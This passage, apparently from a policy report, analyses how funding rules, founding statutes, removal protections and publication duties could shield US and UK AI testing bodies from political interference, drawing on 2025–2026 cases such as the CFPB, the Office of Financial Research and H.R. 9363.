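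In a pocket rescission, the president starts the 45 days so late that one-year money expires before they end. In 2025 President Trump used one to block $4.9 billion in foreign aid, the first in nearly 50 years, according to *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026). The Supreme Court let the cancellation go ahead. In a brief order, it found that the administration had made "a sufficient showing" that the 1974 act did not allow the lawsuit, and it gave weight to the president's role in foreign affairs. The justices added that this was not a final ruling on the merits.

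In September 2026, the president moved to cancel $810 million for domestic programs. The request reached Congress on September 25, five days before the money expired, while the House was away until after the November elections. The White House budget office also ordered agencies to hold back the money from all 11 affected accounts, according to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026).

The White House argues that the act allows pocket rescissions because it doesn't expressly prohibit them. GAO replies that the act requires agencies to make the money available unless Congress passes a bill to cancel it. GAO has the better argument, because under the White House's reading a president could cancel any one-year money that an agency had not committed by mid-August. But GAO can't enforce its opinion without going to court. The budget director, Russell Vought, dismissed the opinion and called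 GAO "hyper partisan", Roll Call reported.

Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026) describes other lawsuits by a group of states, an association of education grant recipients and several housing groups. In the housing case, the judge paused the deadline for canceling $56 million in grants. These plaintiffs may do better than the foreign aid groups did, because the administration can't rely on its powers over foreign affairs. Courts are still an uncertain remedy because, as *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) points out, appropriations law is often exempt from judicial review.

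A testing body would probably have more trouble finding a plaintiff to sue on its behalf. The states and housing groups had lost money they expected to receive. If the White House withheld the US center's budget, the center could hardly sue its own government, and few outsiders could show that they had a legal right to its tests. A contractor or a university with a grant from the center would have a better claim, but only to its own contract or grant money.

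The executive can also withhold the money without sending Congress a request. In 2025 GAO found that the administration had illegally withheld funds for health research grants, the Head Start preschool program and electric vehicle charging, among others, according to Talking Points Memo's *One Agency Has Been Calling Out Trump’s Illegal Impoundment*. No-year money, which doesn't expire, offers only partial protection. The budget office withheld such money from the inspectors general's council. But because no-year money remains available, a court or a later administration can still release it.

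### Funding outside yearly appropriations

Congress can go further and give a body a permanent source of income. Fees alone don't achieve this. The US patent office covers its $5 billion budget with fees, but Congress still includes that budget in the yearly appropriations act. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, created two bodies funded outside the yearly process.

#### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

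The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Each quarter the bureau's director decides how much it needs, up to a cap that rises with inflation, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount from its "combined earnings".

Payday lenders argued that this violated the Constitution, which forbids the government to take money from the Treasury without an appropriation. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two in May 2024. As summarized in Justia's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024), the ruling requires only that a law name a source of public money and a purpose for it. The law doesn't have to fix the amount or make Congress vote each year.

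The ruling protected the funding from legal challenge but not from politicians. In 2025 Congress lowered the cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of a figure based on the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. That November, Vought, who was both the bureau's acting director and the White House budget director, decided that "combined earnings" meant profits. The Federal Reserve was then losing money, so he requested no funding, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought*. The bureau told a court that it expected to run out of money in early 2026.

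Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the funding to continue on December 30, days before the bureau probably could not have paid its staff (Fortune, 2025). Vought then requested $145 million for the quarter, a little over half of what the bureau used to need (PYMNTS, *CFPB Requests $145 Million in Funding After Court Order*). In March a second judge, Edward Davila, called the administration's position a "transparent attempt" to shut the bureau down (Bloomberg Law, *Trump’s CFPB Must Continue Requesting Fed Funds, Court Rules*, 2026). A third court rejected Vought's reading in September and ruled that he had a legal duty to request funds.

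The law's ambiguous phrase "combined earnings" nearly cost the bureau its whole budget. Davila reasoned that if the phrase meant profits, the bureau would probably lose its funding during economic crises, when consumers need the bureau most, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026).

Court orders have kept the bureau open but haven't restored its work. Bank examinations had stopped by January 2026, according to PYMNTS. The administration first tried to dismiss up to 90 percent of the staff, then about two-thirds. An appeals court blocked the second plan in June, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). By then, however, the bureau had announced that it would move all staff to Washington, which was likely to make many resign.

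#### The Office of Financial Research

The Office of Financial Research (OFR), part of the Treasury Department, is a closer parallel to an AI testing body. Its job is to collect data and warn regulators about risks to the financial system. It can require financial companies to hand over data but does not supervise them. Large financial companies pay for it through compulsory charges, and it collects the first six months of its operating costs before the fiscal year starts.

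The office has nevertheless shrunk faster than many agencies that depend on Congress for money. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*.

| Fiscal year | Spending | Staff (full-time equivalent) | Unspent at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 119.1 | 162 | 62.8 |
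| 2025 | 100.5 | 189 | 74.2 |
| 2026, estimate | 85.5 | 72 | 63.8 |
| 2027, estimate | 62.0 | 72 | 61.0 |

The Treasury decided to cut the office's budget, although the office wasn't short of money. It expects to end 2027 with enough to cover almost a full year's spending, though that includes charges collected early for the next year. Companies pay for the office, so the cut saves taxpayers nothing. Their annual charges fall from $94.2 million in 2025 to $52.0 million in 2027. About $23.5 million of the office's 2026 spending was for one-time costs of shrinking, such as severance pay.

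The Treasury says the cuts will make the office more efficient. An anonymous employee told Government Executive that officials "don't want that early warning system" (*A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis*, 2026). That is one person's view of the motive, but the magazine also reports that the administration has limited what the office publishes.

Congress has also threatened the office. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have defunded it. The office survived only because the Senate's adviser on procedure ruled that the provision did not belong in that type of bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* notes that the office's budget and staffing have swung from one administration to the next.

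Representative Bill Foster's *Enhancing Financial Stability Research and Oversight Act* would address the office's main weakness by giving its director sole control of the budget and setting minimum funding and staffing levels, according to Congress.wiki. The bill has not advanced since January 2026. Even if it passed, the office would still depend on who appointed the director, as the CFPB's experience shows.

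### Budgets set by Parliament or published years ahead

Britain's National Audit Office, which audits central government, gets its budget through Parliament rather than a department. The office sends its yearly request to the Public Accounts Commission, a group of members of Parliament (MPs) that includes only one minister. The commission considers the Treasury's advice and presents the request to the House of Commons. A minister who disliked an audit would therefore have to persuade other MPs to cut the office's budget.

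The arrangement has a good record, with no well-known case of a government cutting the office's money over a finding. The office still reduced its costs during the austerity after 2010, as did much of the public sector. The arrangement also relies on MPs' restraint. GAO, the closest American equivalent, serves Congress, which has proposed deep cuts to GAO's budget. The White House has less control over GAO's money, because its budget office doesn't decide when legislative agencies can spend theirs.

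This design suits auditors, who work for Parliament. A testing body that advises ministers and handles secret information would be harder to move under Parliament, though a parliamentary committee could review its budget in private.

The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official economic forecaster, has a milder form of protection. The Treasury pays for it but publishes its budget several years ahead and gives it a separate line in the yearly request to Parliament. If the office thinks its budget is too small, it can tell the Commons Treasury committee directly. The UK institute's figures for future years are also public, but its department described them only as a guide.

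Publishing a budget makes cutting it embarrassing but not illegal. This has worked for the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, whose budget has grown since it opened in 2010. But ministers could still bypass the office without cutting its budget, as they did in September 2022, when they announced large tax cuts without asking it for a forecast. After a change of government, Parliament passed a law in 2024 to prevent a repeat.

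### How the designs compare

The table summarizes how each design would hold up against the four threats.

| Design | Shutdown | Request for a large cut | Hostile legislature | Executive that withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a larger account (US center) | Closes | Department can shrink it | Weak | Weak |
| Separate one-year line | Closes | Congress can keep the full sum | Weak | Money can expire |
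| No-year money | Open while a reserve lasts | Existing money is safe | New law needed to cancel it | Delayed, not lost |
| Outside appropriations (CFPB, OFR) | Open | No yearly request | New law needed | Weak if officials set the amount |
| Set by the legislature (National Audit Office) | Open in Britain; GAO closes | Ministers don't make the request | Weak | Strong |
| Published multi-year budget (Office for Budget Responsibility) | Open in Britain | Cut is visible | Weak | Cut is visible |

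The designs that best protect a body from legislators tend to leave it more exposed to the executive. This would be a poor trade for the US center, because executive branch officials removed its director and reportedly stopped its reports.

### A $30 million body in a bad year

Suppose an American testing body has a budget of $30 million a year, enough for about 67 people at $450,000 each. At the start of its second year, its funding lapses for 43 days, as federal funding did in 2025, and the president proposes cutting its budget by 40 percent, to $18 million. Such a cut would not be unusual. The 2027 budget request would reduce funding for one group of small agencies by 40.2 percent overall.

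Congress could have funded the body in three ways. It could have provided a separate budget line each year, or $60 million at the outset for two years, with no expiry date. Or it could have made AI developers pay a charge. The department would set the total, and half would be collected before each year started.

| | Yearly line | Two years' money at once | Charge on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
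| In hand when the lapse begins | $0 | $30 million | $15 million |
| Spent during the lapse | $0 | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| In hand when it ends | $0 until Congress acts | $26.5 million | $11.5 million |
| Who could impose the 40% cut | Congress, in the yearly act | Congress, by canceling money already provided | The department |

With a yearly budget line, the body closes for about six weeks, or 12 percent of the year. Its staff later receive back pay, so much of the $3.5 million budgeted for those weeks pays for no testing. The body then gets $30 million if Congress ignores the president's proposal, but can afford only about 40 people if Congress accepts it. If the money lasts only one year, a president could also use a pocket rescission in September to cancel whatever the body hasn't committed.

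A body with two years of funding keeps operating through the lapse. The proposed cut can affect the second year only if Congress passes a law canceling $12 million, which would leave $14.5 million for the remaining 322 days. The body is vulnerable at the end of that year, when it needs a new appropriation for its entire budget.

The charge on developers also keeps the testers working, and a proposal to Congress does not affect it. But a hostile secretary could collect $18 million instead of $30 million without anyone's approval, and the developers would be glad to pay less. To prevent this, the law would have to set the amount and require its automatic transfer. A compulsory charge would at least stop a company from withdrawing its money after a bad test result, as it could with a voluntary contribution to the UK institute's Alignment Project.

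The cheapest improvement would be to combine a yearly budget line with no-year money and a reserve. A reserve of about $7.4 million would cover ninety days of spending, enough for two funding lapses as long as the one in 2025. The body could build it up over several years, and the law should forbid the department to use it for anything else.

### The case against protected money

Protecting a budget also makes it harder for elected representatives to control the body it funds. In the CFPB case, the appeals court held that each chamber of Congress should be able to stop an agency's funding by refusing to renew it. The lenders warned that Congress could otherwise free every civilian agency from financial control. Business Law Today's *SCOTUS Reverses Appropriations Clause Invalidation of CFPB Funding* reports critics' argument that other agencies with their own income remained "tethered" to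 some form of political accountability, while the CFPB did not.

The Supreme Court answered the constitutional argument partly by pointing to the first Congress, which let the Customs Service and the Post Office fund themselves from what they collected, with no time limit. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* adds that a legislature that grants permanent funding is using its power over money rather than giving it up. Congress can also change the funding later, as it did when it lowered the CFPB's cap.

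These replies settle whether permanent funding is legal, but not whether it is wise. A yearly vote lets legislators question a body's leaders and stop paying for bad work. Losing that check matters most for regulators such as the CFPB, which can punish companies. It matters less for a testing body that can't block a product or fine anyone, because the public loses less if it performs badly for a few years.

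The recent American cases also suggest that the critics should have worried about the executive branch instead. Because Congress doesn't vote on the OFR's budget each year, the Treasury has more freedom to shrink it. A yearly vote would have given legislators who valued the office a chance to set a minimum budget. Congress could still set a minimum for a testing body by funding it for five years at a time, with a public audit before each renewal.

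## Protecting the mandate, the director and the right to publish

A testing body needs rules about who sets its tasks, who can dismiss its director and who decides whether its reports are published. A secure budget would not have kept Collin Burns in the director's post or prevented the pause in the US center's reports. Several bills in Congress would establish the center in law, but they contain few rules of this kind.

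### The AI Security and Innovation Act

H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (Obernolte, Foushee and colleagues, 2026), has moved further than the other bills. Four Republicans and one Democrat introduced it on June 18, 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) contains most of the terms the committee adopted. The commerce secretary would have to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST within 60 days. The center would test American and foreign models for risks to national and economic security, under voluntary agreements with developers, and would have no regulatory power. The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, but the section creating the center expires five years after enactment.

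That sum is about twice what the center gets now, but less than the president requested for 2027. Jay Obernolte, the bill's main sponsor, called it "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. Roll Call reported that the committee's chair, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but worried about the bill's later progress. Obernolte said the right amount would be clearer when the bill was ready for a full House vote.

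Transformer reports instead that a House rule capping authorizations stopped the funding amendments before anyone formally introduced them. But the committee's record and the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* list the $100 million amendment as offered and withdrawn. The cap may still explain why Obernolte gave up on it.

The bill would let the secretary hire technical experts outside the normal pay rules, for up to the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000. That would help the center recruit senior staff, since its advertised pay stops at $195,200. But the secretary could appoint "not more than 15 personnel under this subsection", which also covers the center's ordinary officers and employees. Read literally, the cap would limit the whole center to 15 people, about half its present size. The sponsors probably meant it only for the specially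 paid experts, and Obernolte offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the cap. Congress should still fix the wording, because a hostile secretary could use the literal reading to justify cuts.

The secretary also "may", but does not have to, study whether to move the center out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed a different department, such as Energy, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and a damaging test result could be unwelcome there. But another department would have other interests, and its head would also answer to the president.

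Two smaller provisions could do more good. One would require the secretary to report the center's budget to Congress every year, so nobody would have to estimate it from NIST's totals. The other would require the White House to include the center's director in any interagency process on AI policy.

### The Great American AI Act and other drafts

*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan (2026) published in June, proposes a larger center. It would put the center in the Commerce Department, without requiring it to be part of NIST, and authorize $100 million a year for three years. The center would license private organizations to audit the leading developers and would refer violations to the attorney general. Part of the $100 million would pay for that work, so it isn't directly comparable with the $20 million in H.R. 9363.

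The draft also lets the director charge fees to the auditors and the largest developers and spend the money without an appropriation. This would protect some of the budget from a shutdown. But the director would have to set the fees by formal rulemaking, which is slow, and the whole section would expire after three years.

A third text, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026), would make the director of NIST, or someone the director chooses, the head of the center. That would make the present acting arrangement permanent.

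| | H.R. 9363, committee version | Great American AI Act draft | American Leadership in AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized sum | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | $10 million, 2027 only |
| Who chooses the director | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | NIST director |
| Fixed term or limits on removal | None | None | None |
| Center's own test results | Director may publish | No rule | No rule |
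| Expires after | 5 years | 3 years | 6 years |

None of these bills is close to becoming law. The committee vote is the last reported step for H.R. 9363. When Transformer reported on Obernolte and Trahan's draft in July, they had not introduced it, and it had lost most Democrats' support over a provision overriding state AI laws. In February, Sen. Young's office (2026) announced a Senate bill that would also authorize the center. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted sources who thought that only a different Senate bill, from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, had a chance before 2027.

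Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire and have to be reintroduced. Congress could still attach one to a larger bill. It passed the National AI Initiative Act, which all three texts would amend, as part of the defense policy act for 2021.

### What a founding statute would have prevented in 2026

Transformer argues that writing the center into law would help protect it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. H.R. 9363 supports the second claim much better than the first.

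The statute would have prevented a secretary from closing the center by press release. It would also have given the center legally required duties, which it lacked when the White House budget office sought layoffs during the 2025 shutdown.

But nobody closed the center in 2026. The bill would have done little about what did happen:

- The secretary could still have replaced Burns, because the bill gives the director no fixed term and requires no reason for a dismissal.
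- The post could still have stayed empty after Chris Fall left. The bill's three-month deadline for appointing a director applies only after the law takes effect, and not to later vacancies.
- The president could still have given the NSA the main role in classified cyber testing. The center would have kept its own legal duty to test models, and its director would have had a right to take part in the discussions.
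- Officials could still have paused the reports, because the bill only says that the director "may" publish evaluations.
- Staff could still have reported to the White House. The bill expressly lets the director send assessments straight to two White House offices.

The bill would have fixed the center's name in law, which was the change in 2026 that mattered least.

Before approving the bill, the committee removed a requirement that the center publish its standards, guidelines and best practices. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), had included that requirement. Both versions made publishing test results optional.

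The committee also changed who decides what the center covers. Under the earlier version, NIST and the center's director would define which AI systems were advanced enough to test. The later version requires them to coordinate the definition with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and CISA. Those officials know things NIST doesn't, but they would also have a way to narrow what the center covers without amending the law.

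### Fixed terms and removal only for cause

A fixed term protects a director only if the law also limits removal to stated causes, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. The commissioner of labor statistics has a four-year term, but President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer less than two years into hers.

The Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal by the president. In 1935, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* let Congress bar the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without legal cause. In 2020 the Court refused to extend that protection to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the trade commission, without giving a legal cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court let the dismissal stand that September while it considered whether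 to overrule the 1935 decision. At the hearing in December, most of the justices seemed inclined to side with the president.

Designers of a testing body should therefore assume that a president can remove the members of a powerful commission at will. The director of the US center is in a different legal position. The Constitution lets Congress give department heads the power to appoint "inferior officers", who work under a Senate-confirmed presidential appointee. In 1886 the Court held that Congress may also restrict a department head's power to dismiss such officers. In its 2020 decision, the Court described the surviving exception as covering inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority.

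The center's director fits that description fairly well, because the commerce secretary makes the appointment and the center can't regulate anyone. H.R. 9363 would keep it that way, so Congress could probably add protection against dismissal without cause. The same protection would be harder to defend in the Great American AI Act, because its director would license auditors and set fees. A testing body may have to choose between more power and a better-protected director. A drafter should check the Court's final opinion in *Slaughter* on inferior officers before relying on this reasoning.

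Even a valid clause against removal may not get a dismissed director reinstated. The second question in *Slaughter* was whether courts can prevent a removal or only award money afterwards. Inspectors general had a milder protection, which required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without giving either. That September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate anyone.

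A notice rule is still worth having. In Burns's case it would have forced the department to explain itself in writing. The statute could also limit how long an acting director may serve, because the general federal vacancies law does so only for posts that need Senate confirmation, and this one doesn't.

### A board with several members

A president has to replace several people to gain control of a board. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other accidents. Like a testing body, it publishes findings and makes recommendations but doesn't regulate anyone. It has five members with five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The law allows members to be removed only for cause.

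In May 2025 Trump removed the vice chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, and Brown sued. The board kept investigating accidents with its remaining members. A testing body with a similar board would not have lost its whole leadership when one person left, and stopping a report would have taken a majority vote.

But a president can also disable a board by leaving it with too few members to act. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, could not decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of its members. The statute would need to let staff keep testing and publishing when seats are empty. Five full-time members would also be a lot for a center with about 30 staff, so part-time scientists who approve methods and reports would make more sense.

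### A laboratory that a contractor runs

The US government owns nuclear weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos but pays contractors to run them. Each lab's director and scientists work for the contractor, so a cabinet secretary can't dismiss them as federal employees, and federal salary limits don't apply in the same way. If the center moved to the Energy Department, as some lawmakers have suggested, a contractor could run it too.

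The department still writes the tasks, can require approval before anything is published, and controls the contract, which it can let end. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract for JASON, a group of independent scientists who had advised it since 1960. The group survived because the agency in charge of nuclear weapons took over as sponsor.

A testing body could copy that by working for several departments from the start. Each department would then have less power over it, but could assume that another would pay. If the contractor running the body is a company or university that depends on one of those departments for much larger contracts, it would have a reason to keep the body from causing trouble.

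### A body under the legislature

The comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has the strongest protection against a president. The comptroller general serves a single 15-year term that only Congress can cut short, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for specific causes. No secretary can rewrite GAO's tasks or hold back its reports. An AI testing unit inside GAO would have the same advantages.

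But a long term protects whoever holds the post. If the Senate confirms the budget office official the president has nominated, the next president will not be able to remove him.

Placing an office in the legislative branch does not always protect it from presidential interference. The US Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress. In May 2025 it released a draft report that questioned some of AI companies' arguments for using copyrighted works in training. The White House dismissed the office's director, Shira Perlmutter, the next day. An appeals court let her return to work that September while her lawsuit continued. The timing makes this one of the closest parallels to retaliation against an AI testing body. However, Trump had dismissed her superior, the Librarian of Congress, two days before her, so the report may not have been the only reason.

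A legislative testing body would also have less to offer developers. They cooperate with the US center partly because it can bring in specialists from the intelligence agencies and speak to the officials who might restrict a model. GAO can audit secret programs, but it would review the executive's decisions rather than help make them.

### The UK institute and bodies at arm's length

The UK institute is legally part of the department that houses it. No act of Parliament defines its duties, guarantees its director a term or requires it to publish. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a planned AI bill would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The government has not introduced that bill.

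The institute's staff have some protection as civil servants. A 2010 law requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after open competition, so a minister can't simply install a friend. Ministers can still force out an official they don't want. In September 2022 the new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, dismissed the Treasury's most senior official, Tom Scholar, within days of taking office.

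The Climate Change Committee is a useful model for a stronger arrangement. Parliament created it in 2008 to advise on emissions targets and to report to Parliament every year on the government's progress. The government must publish a response to each report. Ministers can give the committee directions, but not about the content of its advice or reports. The committee has often used its annual reports to criticize the government that funds it.

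Ministers have kept some control through appointments. After the committee's chair left in June 2023, it had only an interim chair for about two years. It continued to publish critical reports because its legal duty to report did not depend on who held the post. That protection may not last, since the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal the act that created the committee.

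The ban on directing the content of reports would be the easiest part to copy for the UK institute. Ministers could still ask for a test of a particular model and withhold material that endangered security, but they could not tell the testers what to conclude.

### A duty to publish

The US Defense Department has a testing office with a legal duty to publish. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions and sends Congress a yearly report. Congress gave the office responsibility for live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about how well the Bradley armored vehicle protected its crew.

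In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office, saying they would save money. Defense News reported cuts of about 74 percent to its staff and nearly 80 percent to its budget. The office was still required to report, but it had far fewer people to do the testing. In June 2026 GAO warned that the Pentagon would field new weapons faster than the office could find their faults.

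In the summer of 2026, the office removed its public reports from its website, although the law requires it to post its annual reports online, according to Defense News. Readers now need a Defense Department identity card to see the reports, including those that had been public for years. An official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American military weaknesses.

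That is a serious concern about future reports, but a much weaker reason to remove old ones, which adversaries have had years to download. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns against wasteful spending, suggested a different motive, calling it "suspicious" that officials cut the office before proposing a huge increase in military spending. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked the department to explain by August 26 why it had removed the reports.

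The Pentagon case shows three weaknesses that a publication rule for an AI testing body should avoid. The office controlled the only official public collection of its reports, nobody outside the department had to approve the removal, and the duty to publish did not guarantee enough staff to produce useful reports. A better rule could set a deadline, such as 90 days after a model's launch, and require the testing body to send copies to Congress and to a public archive run outside its department. If officials withheld all or part of a report, they would have to tell a congressional committee in writing who decided and why, and the public would at least learn that the report existed.

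H.R. 9363 forbids the center to publish information that a developer "shared with or provided to" it unless the developer agrees. This ban clearly covers trade secrets. A developer could argue that the ban also covers the results of tests on a model it provided, which would let the developer veto an unwelcome report. The bill should also specify that the center's own measurements belong to the center, while allowing a short delay before publication so that the developer can fix any problems.

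Lieu's bill would instead let staff, outside researchers and members of the public report violations of NIST's scientific integrity rules confidentially and anonymously. If officials told a tester to soften a conclusion, the tester could report it. This might deter interference and would provide better evidence of it, but it would not by itself get the tester's findings published.

### How the protections compare

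The table shows whether each protection guards against the four kinds of event described in earlier sections. "Yes" means that officials could do the same thing again only with a new law or by breaking an existing one.

| Protection | Mandate rewritten | Director removed | Reports halted | Staff dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute like H.R. 9363 | Partly: duties are fixed, priorities are not | No: the secretary needs no reason | No: publication is optional | Partly: legal duties require some staff |
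| Removal only for cause | No: superiors can still change the tasks | Partly: courts may not reinstate | Partly: a director can refuse with less fear | No: it covers one person |
| Multi-member board | Partly: if the board sets priorities | Partly: a president may replace members | Partly: a majority must agree | No: the department still controls jobs |
| Contractor-run laboratory | No: the department writes the tasks | Partly: the department can press the contractor | No: the contract can require approval | Partly: the contract can end |
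| Body under the legislature, like GAO | Yes: the executive can't set its tasks | Yes: only Congress can remove the head | Partly: officials can classify evidence | Partly: Congress can cut the budget |
| UK statutory body, like the Climate Change Committee | Yes: its main duties are in an act | Partly: ministers can leave the chair empty | Yes: ministers can't direct the content | Partly: ministers control the money |
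| Duty to publish, with an outside archive | No: it doesn't cover the choice of tests | No: it doesn't cover appointments | Partly: officials can still claim secrecy | No: the Pentagon office lost most of its staff |

No row in the table has four yeses, so a designer has to combine protections. A founding statute with a strict publication rule and a requirement to give reasons for removing the director would protect against most of what happened to the US center in 2026, and would avoid the constitutional doubts about boards and powerful directors. Staff are the hardest to protect, because even if a government can't dismiss them, it can usually stop funding their posts.

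### Insulation and influence

The UK institute has almost none of these protections, yet Transformer judged in July 2026 that the institute appeared to have more influence across government than the US center. Transformer cited the institute's contributions to regulation, its work with the National Cyber Security Centre and its staff's close links to the prime minister. This evidence comes from one publication and shows the institute's access more than its effect on decisions, but it is consistent with the US center's small part in the June decisions.

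One explanation is that ministers listen to people they trust and can replace. They may share secrets and half-formed plans with an adviser inside government, but not with an independent body that might publicly criticise them. On this view, a stronger legal position would reduce the institute's influence. For example, Jade Leung could hardly remain both the prime minister's AI adviser and a senior officer of a body meant to be independent of the prime minister.

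The American record weakens that explanation. The US center also had no legal protection in June 2026, yet officials left it out of the most important discussions, so being easy to control did not make it influential. The UK institute's larger staff and budget, and several years of support from successive governments, probably explain more of the difference than the lack of a statute does.

A law can also create influence. H.R. 9363 would guarantee a place in White House discussions, and the British government has a duty to respond to the Climate Change Committee. Neither provision makes officials follow the advice, but both make it harder for them to deny that it was given.

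None of the American bills specifies what should happen when a test goes badly. Five Democratic senators raised this in an August 3 letter to the officials involved in the June decisions (Sen. Schiff's office, 2026). They argued that evaluating models rigorously and predictably "requires a statutory framework", and asked which agencies decide, by what standards, and how a company can challenge the result. A law that settled those questions could give the center's findings a definite role, for example by requiring officials to obtain its written assessment before restricting a model.

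That would also make every test matter more, and so increase the temptation to control the testers. The more a government's decisions depend on a body's findings, the more protection its director and reports need. Britain could start by protecting the reports. It could leave the institute in the Cabinet Office, where it has the prime minister's attention, and pass a short law that stops ministers from changing its conclusions.
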